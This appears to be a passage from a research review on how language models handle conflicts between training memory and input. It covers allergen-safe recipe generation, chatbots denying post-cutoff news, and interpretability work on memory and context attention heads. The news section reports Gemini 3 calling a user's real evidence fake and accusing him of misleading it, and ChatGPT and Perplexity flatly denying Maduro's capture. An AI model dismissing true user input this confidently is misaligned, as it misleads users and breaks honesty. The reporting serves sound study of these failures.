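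The share of given ingredients that a recipe uses is a flawed measure when the user's list contains an allergen. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025) told several very small models to replace allergens such as milk, eggs and fish. For one of them, Phi-2, the share fell from 59% to 30%. The researchers think the longer instructions overwhelmed the models, but some of the fall may be correct behaviour. If the list is flour, sugar, milk and eggs, a model that properly replaces the milk and eggs uses only half of it. The share should therefore be calculated after forbidden ingredients are removed from the list.

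Recipes written by people don't score 100% either. In *ReciFine*, Ibrahim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.2 million recipes from the web and found that 47.2% of the listed ingredients never appear by name in the directions. Many of these ingredients are probably used, because a cook may write "mix the dry ingredients" without naming the flour, but a program that matches words would count them as unused.

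Negation causes further errors. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026), which also tests its method on food, counts an allergen as present if the ingredient list names it and there is no negation within 80 characters of its first mention. This prevents "dairy-free" from counting as dairy. But the rule could overlook the milk in "milk, no added sugar", and it would miss an allergen that is negated at first mention but listed later without negation.

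All of these measures also need a check that the answer is a recipe, because GPT-5.2's refusal contains no violations, and neither does a blank page. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) includes such a check in its training reward for recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The reward is the share of the five ingredients that are absent, but an empty or very short answer scores zero. A recipe with only one banned ingredient scores 80%, which may be sensible for training but would be dangerous as a pass mark for someone with an allergy.

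### Putting the ingredients in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to give the model a list of suitable ingredients. When Hwang and colleagues gave models only the name of a recipe, low-fat, dairy-free clam chowder, the models tended to use coconut milk, which is dairy-free but high in fat. When the prompt also included the original recipe's ingredients, the models correctly used soy or rice milk, since they no longer had to find a substitute that met both conditions.

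Longer ingredient lists are harder for models to follow. Li and colleagues tested whether recipes mentioned every ingredient they were given. GPT-4 succeeded 100% of the time with 5 ingredients, 80% with 10 and 45% with 15. Models often began with a sentence that named the dish and a few of its ingredients, then left out the rest. That opening may have led them to write a recipe closer to a familiar dish.

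Their remedy was to check which ingredients were missing, have the model write new text that included them, and merge it with the first answer. With up to five rounds of this, GPT-3.5's success rate rose to 100% for all three list lengths, up from 54% for the longest. However, the test only checks that the words appear, so a recipe can pass by including a tiny amount of each ingredient. The method also does nothing to keep forbidden ingredients out.

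Better training data can also make a model stick more closely to the ingredients in its prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues used a program to label the foods, tools, actions and quantities in each recipe's directions, then trained models to write recipes from these labels. People rated recipes from the best model, Mistral 7B, as more accurate when the prompt contained the ingredients from the directions (4.39 out of 5) rather than those from the recipe's ingredient list (4.11).

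Prompts with all ten kinds of label produced recipes much closer to the originals, partly because those prompts included more information from the originals. People rated these recipes slightly lower overall than those written from ingredients alone. The study didn't test exclusions, but its labels could help researchers detect forbidden foods in a recipe's steps that a check of the ingredient list would miss.

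### Editing a recipe that already exists

A user who already has a recipe may want only one ingredient removed. *Assistive Recipe Editing through Critiquing* (Antognini, Faltings and colleagues, 2022) describes RecipeCrit, a small model built for this. It turns the title, ingredients and steps into a list of numbers, z. One part of the model predicts the ingredients from z, and another writes the steps from z and those ingredients.

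To remove butter, the program sets the desired value for butter to 0 and measures how far the predicted ingredients are from the desired ones. It then calculates the gradient g, the direction in which a change to z would increase this error fastest, and moves z a small distance α the other way:

new z = z − α × g / ‖g‖

‖g‖ is the length of g, so dividing by it leaves only the direction. The program repeats the change to z, then writes a new recipe from the result. Because z represents the whole recipe, removing butter can also change other ingredients and the steps that depend on them.

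RecipeCrit removed the unwanted ingredient in 95.8% of cases and BART, a standard language model, in 95.4%. Both probably succeeded mostly because the researchers had first hidden the ingredient and every step that mentioned it. RecipeCrit kept more of the original recipe and was better at adding ingredients, succeeding in 66.3% of cases compared with 41.1% for BART.

The attempts to add ingredients show that checking only the ingredient list isn't enough. Even when the researchers inserted the new ingredient into the list themselves, BART's steps mentioned it only 41% of the time. The steps can follow the usual recipe even when the list follows the user's request, so a recipe with a nut-free list could still add pine nuts in the last step. Antognini and colleagues warn people with severe allergies that their system doesn't guarantee complete removal, and a 95.8% success rate still means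 about one failure in 24.

### Checking against an allergen list

Once the model has written a recipe, a separate program can check each ingredient against a list of allergens. Vij and colleagues built such a system, which replaces any ingredient it finds in its database with a listed substitute. The system can correct the recipe when a language model puts almond milk in a nut-free dish, but only if someone has added almond milk to the database.

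The program also needs a rule for foods it doesn't recognise. *From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) describes a filter for meals that a model suggests to people who need to control their blood sugar. It rejects any meal that breaks a rule, and if a food isn't in its database, it flags the affected rules as impossible to verify. An allergen checker should do the same, because treating an unknown sauce as safe could let an allergen through.

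Avoiding an ingredient can also mean avoiding products that contain it and equipment that has touched it. For a user with a seafood allergy, the meal planner in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent System Driven by LLMs for Meal-Level Personalized Nutrition Management* (2026) excluded fish stock and Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies. It also recommended separate fryers, a precaution against contamination that an ingredient list would not show.

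Once a check finds a violation, the model has to revise the recipe without breaking something else. Replacing cheddar with a cashew sauce, for example, fixes a dairy violation but creates a nut violation. *ContextGuard* tries to prevent this by having the model sort its draft into confirmed rules, confirmed facts, possible omissions and possible errors. The model may then change only the last two groups, and the program discards the revision if it departs too far from the draft. On CL-bench, which includes recipe tasks among many others, this method raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved from 9.6% to 13.9%.

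This method is weak on allergies because the same model writes and audits the draft. If the model doesn't recognise almond milk as a nut product, it may list "contains no nuts" among the confirmed rules and so keep the mistake from being corrected. Violations should therefore be identified using an outside allergen list, in both the first draft and the revised recipe.

Even then, a database can't show what is in a particular packet. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* tested GPT-4 on products for people with skin allergies. Some of the model's recommendations were invalid, and some could trigger a related allergy. The paper advises patients to check a chatbot's suggestions against an established allergen database and the current product label or the manufacturer's information.

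## Dates and news: chatbots that reject events after their training

In most of the experiments with contradictory documents, the document was false and the model's memory was right. With news it is usually the other way round. A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, so a user who mentions a later event is giving the model true input that its memory can't confirm and may contradict. In two widely reported incidents, chatbots rejected such input, though they had very different information to work with.

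### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Gemini insisted it was 2024. Its pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

Karpathy then tried to prove the date with images and search results. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that Gemini called them fake, and The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that Gemini also suggested he was trying to mislead it. Once Gemini could search the web itself, it accepted the date and apologised.

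In this knowledge conflict, the input contained evidence for the context answer, 2025, but the model kept giving the memory answer. Oddly, the search results Karpathy supplied didn't change its answer, but results from its own search tool did. Training may teach a model to give more weight to its search tool than to a user, who can paste in anything. One conversation isn't enough to test this, since the tool's results may have contained better evidence.

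### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the capture of Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press had a report online by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Within hours of the raid, Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked several chatbots about the capture.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, rejected the premise of the question and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

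Barrett stated in his question that the capture had happened but, unlike Karpathy, gave no evidence for it. ChatGPT could have searched for some but apparently didn't. More searching would probably have prevented its mistake, but it may not help a model that dismisses real search results as fake.

### Training cutoff or search routing?

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Marcus similarly explained that language models on their own are stuck at the time of their training.

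The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put Wired's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't be the whole explanation. The Tow Center blames search routing, the automated process that decides whether a prompt needs a search. Searches cost money and slow answers, so chatbots don't run one for every question, and the companies don't disclose how the routing works.

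Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer computing resources to it, so the answer could have relied on old data.

The Tow Center has the better argument. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT didn't already know about the raid, but Claude and Google's chatbot can't have learned about it in training either, and they answered correctly. The retest is weaker evidence because by 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have changed something. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after Wired's test and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem, but if ChatGPT searches on only some attempts, it could have answered correctly without a patch.

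Routing also doesn't explain why ChatGPT flatly denied the event. A model that hasn't searched can still say that the event may have happened after its training, so the denial was a separate mistake from the failure to search.

### How often chatbots decide to search

Chatbots differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 825 of them, Grok-4.3 to 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584 and GPT-5.3-chat to 140.

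Part of the difference comes from developers' instructions about when to search, but the model's own tendency to search matters more. The researchers swapped these instructions between OpenAI models. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat, while GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to only 169 with o4-mini's instructions.

Searching more often doesn't guarantee better answers. When the researchers turned search off for the prompts that had triggered it, GPT-5.3-chat's average factual accuracy score fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5, but Claude's rose from 3.29 to 3.41. Many of the 1,000 prompts didn't need recent information, so GPT-5.3-chat's low search rate doesn't mean it missed hundreds of necessary searches.

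Kale (2025) measured how often models failed to search when they needed to, in tests run in August 2026 for an updated version of *Look It Up*. The 288 questions were about things that had changed since the models' training, such as who runs a company. GPT-5-mini searched for 87.5% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 91.0%, GPT-5 for 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 93.9%. When a model didn't search, it never answered correctly, which is expected because the questions were chosen for having out-of-date old answers.

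Overall accuracy was between 61% and 71%. The published counts imply that failing to search caused about 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors but only about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In most of the remaining errors, the model searched with a poor query or found poor sources. These questions used words such as "current", which signal that a search is needed. A question that assumes a surprising event happened, as Barrett's did, may be less likely to trigger a search.

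### Users' accounts of Gemini's reasoning

Gemini shows users a summary of its reasoning, and several people have reported anecdotally that these summaries treat the present as fiction. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI, which the reasoning summary described as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Another user found in February 2026 that Gemini's reasoning dismissed real search results as satire or a simulation, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable. If that is typical, tests that check only the final answer miss much of this behaviour.

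Similar complaints about an older model appear in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One user reports that the model gave the correct date in the Gemini app but not in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another suggests that the app has tools for looking up the date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was converting a website with Google's coding tool, which offered to add references about a war but gave links that didn't work, while the Gemini app gave good ones. These comparisons fit the idea that the product around a model can matter as much as the model, but the users didn't control for different prompts or versions.

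These incidents show that the failure happens in products people use, and Karpathy's shows that it can persist after a user supplies evidence. They can't show how often it happens, because people share conversations in which a chatbot argues about the year but not the many in which it gets the date right. ChatGPT's wrong answers about Maduro also don't mean that it was wrong about most news that week. Measuring the rate requires asking many questions, chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

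### Telling a model the date

Many developers put the current date in the system prompt, the hidden text that a model receives before the user's message. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested whether including the date changes more than the year the model states. Their second measure uses verb tense. They give the model the words "In 1960 there", record the probabilities it assigns to "was", "is", "will" and similar verbs, and repeat this for other years. The current year implied by the model's grammar is the first year for which present and future forms together are more probable than past forms.

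Researchers trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with a date in its system prompt, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the supplied year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For example, when the prompt set the year to 2041, the model output that year, but its tenses implied 2024.

The figure is low partly because most of the tested years were far from any date when someone would use the model, and only an exact match counted. The tenses did match when the prompt gave the year as 2029. Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the supplied year, and its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases. The experiment shows that a model can repeat a date correctly while other habits from its training still reflect an earlier time, but not that those habits make it reject news.

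The training cutoff a model states can also be earlier than its actual one. *LLMLagBench (2025)* lists April 2024 as Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff, but its developer gives January 2025. For Claude 3 Opus, the stated cutoff is 2021 and the actual one is August 2023. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events for years, so training data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

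A supplied date can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Changing from one date to another within 2024 to 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancelled out, so total scores moved by only about 2 percentage points.

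Dates far from the present lowered two Llama models' scores more. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the knowledge test by 36.5 points, and dates in 1941 and 1963 lowered some of Llama-3.2-3B's scores by about 20. Most of these losses came from refusals to answer. No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a significant loss in any model, which suggests that an ordinary date after the cutoff does not by itself make these models refuse.

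### Showing a model evidence of recent events

The closest systematic test to Karpathy's conversation comes from Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's page of current events, all about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after the seven tested models were trained. For each model, they kept the claims it had judged false without evidence, then showed it the evidence that Wikipedia cites and asked again.

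In a separate test, they gave the models false evidence against older claims that the models had judged correctly. The table shows the results of both tests. Its last column is calculated from the accuracy rates the paper reports before and after the false evidence.

| Model | True recent events still judged false after correct evidence | Correct verdicts lost after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
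| Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 42.8% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected nearly three quarters of the true events after seeing the evidence, so Karpathy's experience with its successor was probably not an isolated case. But these percentages cover only claims that a model had already judged false, and the models had to call each claim true or false and could not express doubt. All the recent claims were also true, so a model that called everything true would get a perfect score. Llama3-8B's low figure may partly reflect a tendency to do this. All seven models are old by current standards.

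Newer models with web search still make mistakes about recent events, though often for a different reason. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it.

The researchers then reran failed questions, giving the model only the pages that contained the answer. If it succeeded, but failed again when they added the other search results, they attributed the failure to distraction. Distraction was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the newest page doesn't always work. When someone asks who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an old page may report a tie that has since been broken, while a newer one names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only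 among artists.

This seems to contradict Kale's finding that models seldom misused good evidence once they had it. The results probably differ because Kale's questions each needed one simple fact, whereas Hu and colleagues included questions that experts had rewritten until leading models consistently failed.

### When doubt is reasonable

A chatbot that accepted every claim about recent events would be easy to mislead, but rejecting more claims doesn't reliably protect a model from false evidence. Llama3-8B accepted almost every true event, but it changed 69% of its correct verdicts when the evidence was false. Phi-4 rejected the most true events and still changed half of its correct verdicts. DeepSeek-v3 rejected fewer true events than Phi-4 and changed a smaller share of its correct verdicts.

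A model can also reasonably doubt pictures of a real event. Viral photographs appeared to show Maduro under armed guard at an airfield, and EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in videos that supposedly showed Venezuelans celebrating. A model could correctly dismiss these images as fake and still be wrong to conclude that the capture hadn't happened.

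A model should, however, assume that time has passed since its training cutoff, even without evidence. Suppose a developer releases a model nine months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the next 18 months. The average conversation then takes place 18 months after the cutoff. A model with training data through 2024 should therefore treat 2025 or 2026 as more likely than 2024. Gemini may have been justified in doubting Karpathy's pictures, but it should not have been confident that the year was 2024.

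The capture of a president is much less predictable, and without a search ChatGPT had good reason not to accept Barrett's claim. It could have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and it couldn't confirm the report. Perplexity came closer to this by dating its information to late 2025, but it still contradicted a user who was right, saying there had been no capture.

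## Evidence from inside the models

A model that is given "The capital of Poland is London" and answers "London" may have retrieved "Warsaw" and overridden it, or may never have retrieved it. To find out which, researchers record the numbers that pass through the network, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 13 billion weights or fewer.

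### What each method can prove

The logit lens, which Rana used on forbidden words, turns the running total at any layer into token probabilities. Researchers can apply the same calculation to a single attention head to see how much it adds directly to the logits of "London" and "Warsaw". Both methods take measurements without changing the network, so they can't prove that what they measure affects the answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Competition of Mechanisms* that the lens can be misleading, especially in early layers.

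Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, trained probes to tell whether a passage agreed with or contradicted what a model had learned in training. The probes worked best on the middle layers. This shows that those layers contain information about the conflict, but not that the model uses it. The vision-encoder probe had the same weakness. The contradictory passages were made by swapping names, which can produce absurd text, so the probes may partly have detected odd passages rather than conflicts with what the model had learned.

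Switching off an attention head, or scaling its output, can show whether the head affects the model's answer. If the answer changes, the head's output mattered for that prompt. But the intervention also puts the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and later layers respond to that state. If the answer stays the same, another head may have performed the same function.

Researchers can also run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy activity from one run into the other. If the answer switches, the copied activity was enough to switch it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a stricter version called path patching in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They replaced one head's output while holding every other head at its original value, which separates that head's effect from the changes it would cause in the others.

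### From the prompt to the answer

Jin and colleagues traced prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The model computes its answer at the last position, after "A:".

In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks add information to each word at its own position. Ortu and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". At the second mention of the subject, the first feed-forward block raised the true answer's logit from 0.9 to 1.93 on average. The false answer doesn't need this step because it is already in the prompt.

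Attention heads then carry information from the question to the last position. When Jin and colleagues stopped that position from attending to the question's words, the answer's probability fell. The words for the relation ("capital") mattered a few layers before the country's name did.

In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring the two candidate answers to the last position. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false city made the true capital more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made the true capital less probable. So a sentence that says the capital of Poland is London can also help the model recall Warsaw, because it mentions Poland.

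In both studies, attention has more direct influence than the feed-forward blocks at this stage. The feed-forward blocks may still hold facts, since late heads may be moving information that those blocks added earlier. Some heads also seem to hold facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that carry the country's name to the last position. One of them also partly converts the country into its capital, which fits Augenstein's suspicion that attention weights store knowledge.

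Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 31 of their models and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where the lens can first detect which answer the model will give, but the network may select that answer earlier in a form that the lens can't detect.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. Xie and colleagues had found that models gave the answer they learned in training more often when the input supported both that answer and a conflicting one. Some answers that researchers attribute to memory in such tests may therefore come from the input.

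### Heads for memory and heads for context

The Polish example comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They calculated how much more each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the logit of the true capital than to that of the false one. They called heads that consistently favoured the true capital "memory heads" and those that favoured the false one "in-context heads", which later papers call "context heads".

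They then multiplied one memory head's output by −0.7. Over 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. The researchers describe this as turning the head down, but multiplying by a negative number reverses the head's output, so the head made the true capital less likely. The result therefore doesn't show that the head normally contributes that much.

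Making the model rely more on memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. The head matters for capitals, but it does not control the choice between memory and context for facts in general. It also promotes geographical words in general, and the method failed on a dataset with many other kinds of fact, where both memory answers and context answers became rarer.

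Ortu and colleagues found that some attention heads favour the true answer more by preventing the model from copying the false one than by recalling the fact. GPT-2 small preferred the false answer in 96% of their 10,000 prompts. Two heads accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against that answer. Both attended mainly to the false word and lowered its logit, while doing little to promote the true answer.

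The researchers tested this by multiplying these two heads' attention to the false word by five, which raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to 50%. More attention to "Google" thus made the model less likely to output it. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three attention values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

Jin and colleagues removed groups of attention heads identified by path patching. On questions about capitals, averaged over eight models, removing heads that favoured the context raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that favoured memory raised the share based on the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen using capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, so this result is more general than that of Yu and colleagues.

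Telling a model to use the context sometimes worked nearly as well as removing attention heads. With that instruction, LLaMA2-7B answered questions about capitals from the context 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.4% after heads were removed. But telling GPT-2 XL to use its memory reduced its answers from memory from 59.2% to 12.5%. Jin and colleagues didn't test how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities, and they warn that those heads may have other functions.

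### When heads change roles

These studies mostly searched for heads using a single false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) also used prompts with no false statement and prompts with a whole paragraph of invented evidence. In one test on a small Gemma model with 26 layers, they switched off each layer's attention block and feed-forward block, one block at a time. Switching off a block raised the true answer's probability in all three conditions for only six of the 26 attention blocks and only one feed-forward block.

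They then took the four heads whose removal most increased the context answer's probability after a single false sentence. With the invented paragraph, removing two of these heads had the opposite effect. For one head, the change in the context answer's probability went from +0.13 to −0.17. (The paper calls these four "context heads", but a head whose removal helps the context answer would be a memory head in the earlier studies.)

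Fouilhé and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions slight, which is debatable because the invented paragraphs are about 120 tokens long and the false sentences are much shorter. But both contain the same false claim, so a head that truly specialised in memory should have favoured memory in both.

Li and colleagues also found that the gains from switching off individual heads don't simply add together when several are switched off at once. They chose heads that each made the true answer more likely when switched off alone. With an invented paragraph in the prompt, the true answer's probability was 0.03 before any heads were switched off. It rose to 0.12 with the best head switched off and 0.24 with the best three, but was only 0.14 with the best ten.

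A toy model with two layers and one head per layer suggests why. The first head marks which word the model could copy. The second head can then either copy that word ("London") or recall the fact linked to the subject ("Warsaw"). In this model the memory answer wins if

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

where C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the second head gives to the word "London" and to Poland, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes "London" and "Warsaw". Suppose C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2. The right side is then about 7.4 and the left about 5.4, so the model answers "London".

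Switching off the first head removes the mark, so the second head recalls Warsaw. A researcher who tested the heads separately would have classified both as context heads, but switching off both also removes the source of "Warsaw". Li and colleagues also show that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training on copying and recall produces a head that does both tasks.

Their remedy is to run the model twice. They pick about five heads that have the desired effect in every condition, record those heads' outputs in an unaltered run, and add scaled copies of the outputs in the second run. When the prompt contained an invented paragraph, this raised the Gemma model's average accuracy across six kinds of fact from 0.2% to 73.4%. The same method with only one run reached 52.7%, and the head removal of Jin and colleagues reached 42.4%.

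The distinction between memory heads and context heads holds only partly. Some heads favour one source in every prompt researchers have tried, and the two-run method depends on these heads. Others favour different sources in different prompts, so the label describes a head's effect in an experiment rather than a fixed function.

Specialised heads may also be less important in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

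### One direction that selects the source

A model might also select which source to use before it retrieves either answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a step. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of prompts with the same false passage and question. One prompt in each pair told the model to use only the context, and the other told it to ignore the context. The trained model followed both instructions in about 95% of pairs.

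Next they copied activity between the two prompts in a pair. Copying the attention output at the last position in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. When the copied activity came from the prompt that said to use the context, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and later layers seem to use that information to retrieve the answer.

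The running total after layer 16 is a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Minder and colleagues searched for a single direction u in this space that represents the choice. They then set the position along it by hand:

new h = h − (u · h)u + c × u

The direction u has length 1, so u · h measures how far h extends along it. The formula replaces that part of h with a fixed amount c and leaves the rest unchanged. With c = 6 the model should follow the context, and with c = −6 it should follow what it learned in training.

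Without any instruction in the prompt, this produced the right answer to both versions for 83% of pairs in the trained model. That figure alone is not strong evidence that the model normally uses this direction, because a search that adjusts 4,096 numbers to switch answers may well find something that works. More convincingly, the same direction worked for 73% of pairs in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never been trained on the task. Versions of the model that obeyed the instructions better also showed a larger difference between the two prompts along this direction (a correlation of 0.908).

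The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, although each model family needed its own. The method works best when the model can copy the answer from the context. It is more effective if the context states that (5 + 1)/2 = 7 than if it states that 5 + 1 = 8 and leaves the model to divide by 2. This may be related to Bae and colleagues' finding that, in code, a direction from question answering rarely changed which source a program followed.

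Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction also affects instruction-following in general. If it does, it may represent something broader than a choice between context and memory.

### Steering with separate features

A single direction can mix several ideas, so changing it may have side effects. Sparse autoencoder features, which the Taboo experiment also used, are easier to tell apart. Each has its own vector, and *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes how to steer a model with one such vector and a number that sets the strength.

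Zhao and colleagues instead changed a small group of features together. They gave models passages that contradicted their memory and sorted the cases by whether the model followed the passage. They then kept the features whose activity had the highest mutual information with the model's choice. They classed features as context features if they were more active when the model followed the passage, and as memory features if they were more active when it answered from memory.

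Let zᵢ be the current activity of feature i, cᵢ the average activity of a context feature when the model follows the context, and mᵢ the average activity of a memory feature when it follows memory. To push the model towards memory, the method calculates two amounts:

amount to remove from a context feature = the smaller of zᵢ and cᵢ

amount to add to a memory feature = mᵢ − zᵢ, or 0 if that is negative

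For example, if a context feature is at 2 and its average is 3, the method subtracts only 2, because activity can't fall below zero. If a memory feature is at 1 and its average is 4, the method adds 3. It then converts these changes into changes to the model's activations, multiplies them by a chosen strength and applies them at the last position of the prompt. Swapping the two groups pushes the model towards the context.

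Zhao and colleagues changed only these features because an autoencoder reproduces the original activity imperfectly. When they replaced the activity with the autoencoder's full reconstruction, accuracy fell almost to zero.

The method changed fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers of Gemma-2 9B. Across the tests, it outperformed earlier ways of editing a model's activity by about 10% and contrastive decoding by about 15%. In Llama3-8B, the researchers edited layers 13 to 16, close to where Minder and colleagues located the choice between the input and what the model learned in training in Llama-3.1. In Gemma-2 9B they edited later layers, between 23 and 31 with some skipped, so the choice may happen at different depths in different models.

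Neither kind of steering shows whether the passage is true, so someone still has to decide which source the model should follow. Augenstein also reports a comparison of many methods for changing how models use context, including some that intervene in the network. The comparison covered several datasets, including real web documents, and no method was clearly the best overall.

### The dark space

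The logit lens shows only the part of a model's activity that affects the logits. The network's last step multiplies the running total by a large matrix to get the logits, and changing the total along some directions barely changes them. Researchers call these directions the dark space. Earlier work had linked the dark space mainly to the first token of a prompt, which often receives a lot of surplus attention from the attention heads.

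In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether the dark space also helps models use their context. They ranked the 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B by how strongly the last step responds to them and took the weakest 5% (205 directions).

The experiment split the activity at each token in layers 20 to 23 into a visible part and a dark part. It left the first token unchanged and shuffled the dark parts among the others, so each of those tokens kept its own visible part but received another token's dark part. It then rescaled the result to its original length.

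Any shuffling might damage a model, so the researchers also shuffled enough directions from the middle of the ranking to harm the prediction of ordinary text by the same amount. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the target answer a higher average probability per token than an alternative. The target is the false answer in the passage for the first two datasets and the true answer for the others.

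| Dataset | Undisturbed | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage with a swapped name) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| ConflictQA (invented passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Sports (no passage) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Celebrity (no passage) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Shuffling more dark directions lowered the NQ-Swap score further, to 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, and 0.37 with 128.

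Scores on the last three datasets barely changed because these datasets consist of yes–no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Pakistan. The model has to answer them from memory, so disrupting its access to a passage makes no difference. The questions are also much shorter than the passages, but that doesn't make them immune to shuffling, since shuffling the middle directions lowered their scores by 14 to 17 points. A closer comparison would use long prompts that the model still has to answer from memory.

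Scores fell less on ConflictQA than on NQ-Swap, perhaps because ConflictQA's passages repeat the false answer. One passage names the wrong author of a book four times. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much less affected than Qwen, and its NQ-Swap score fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

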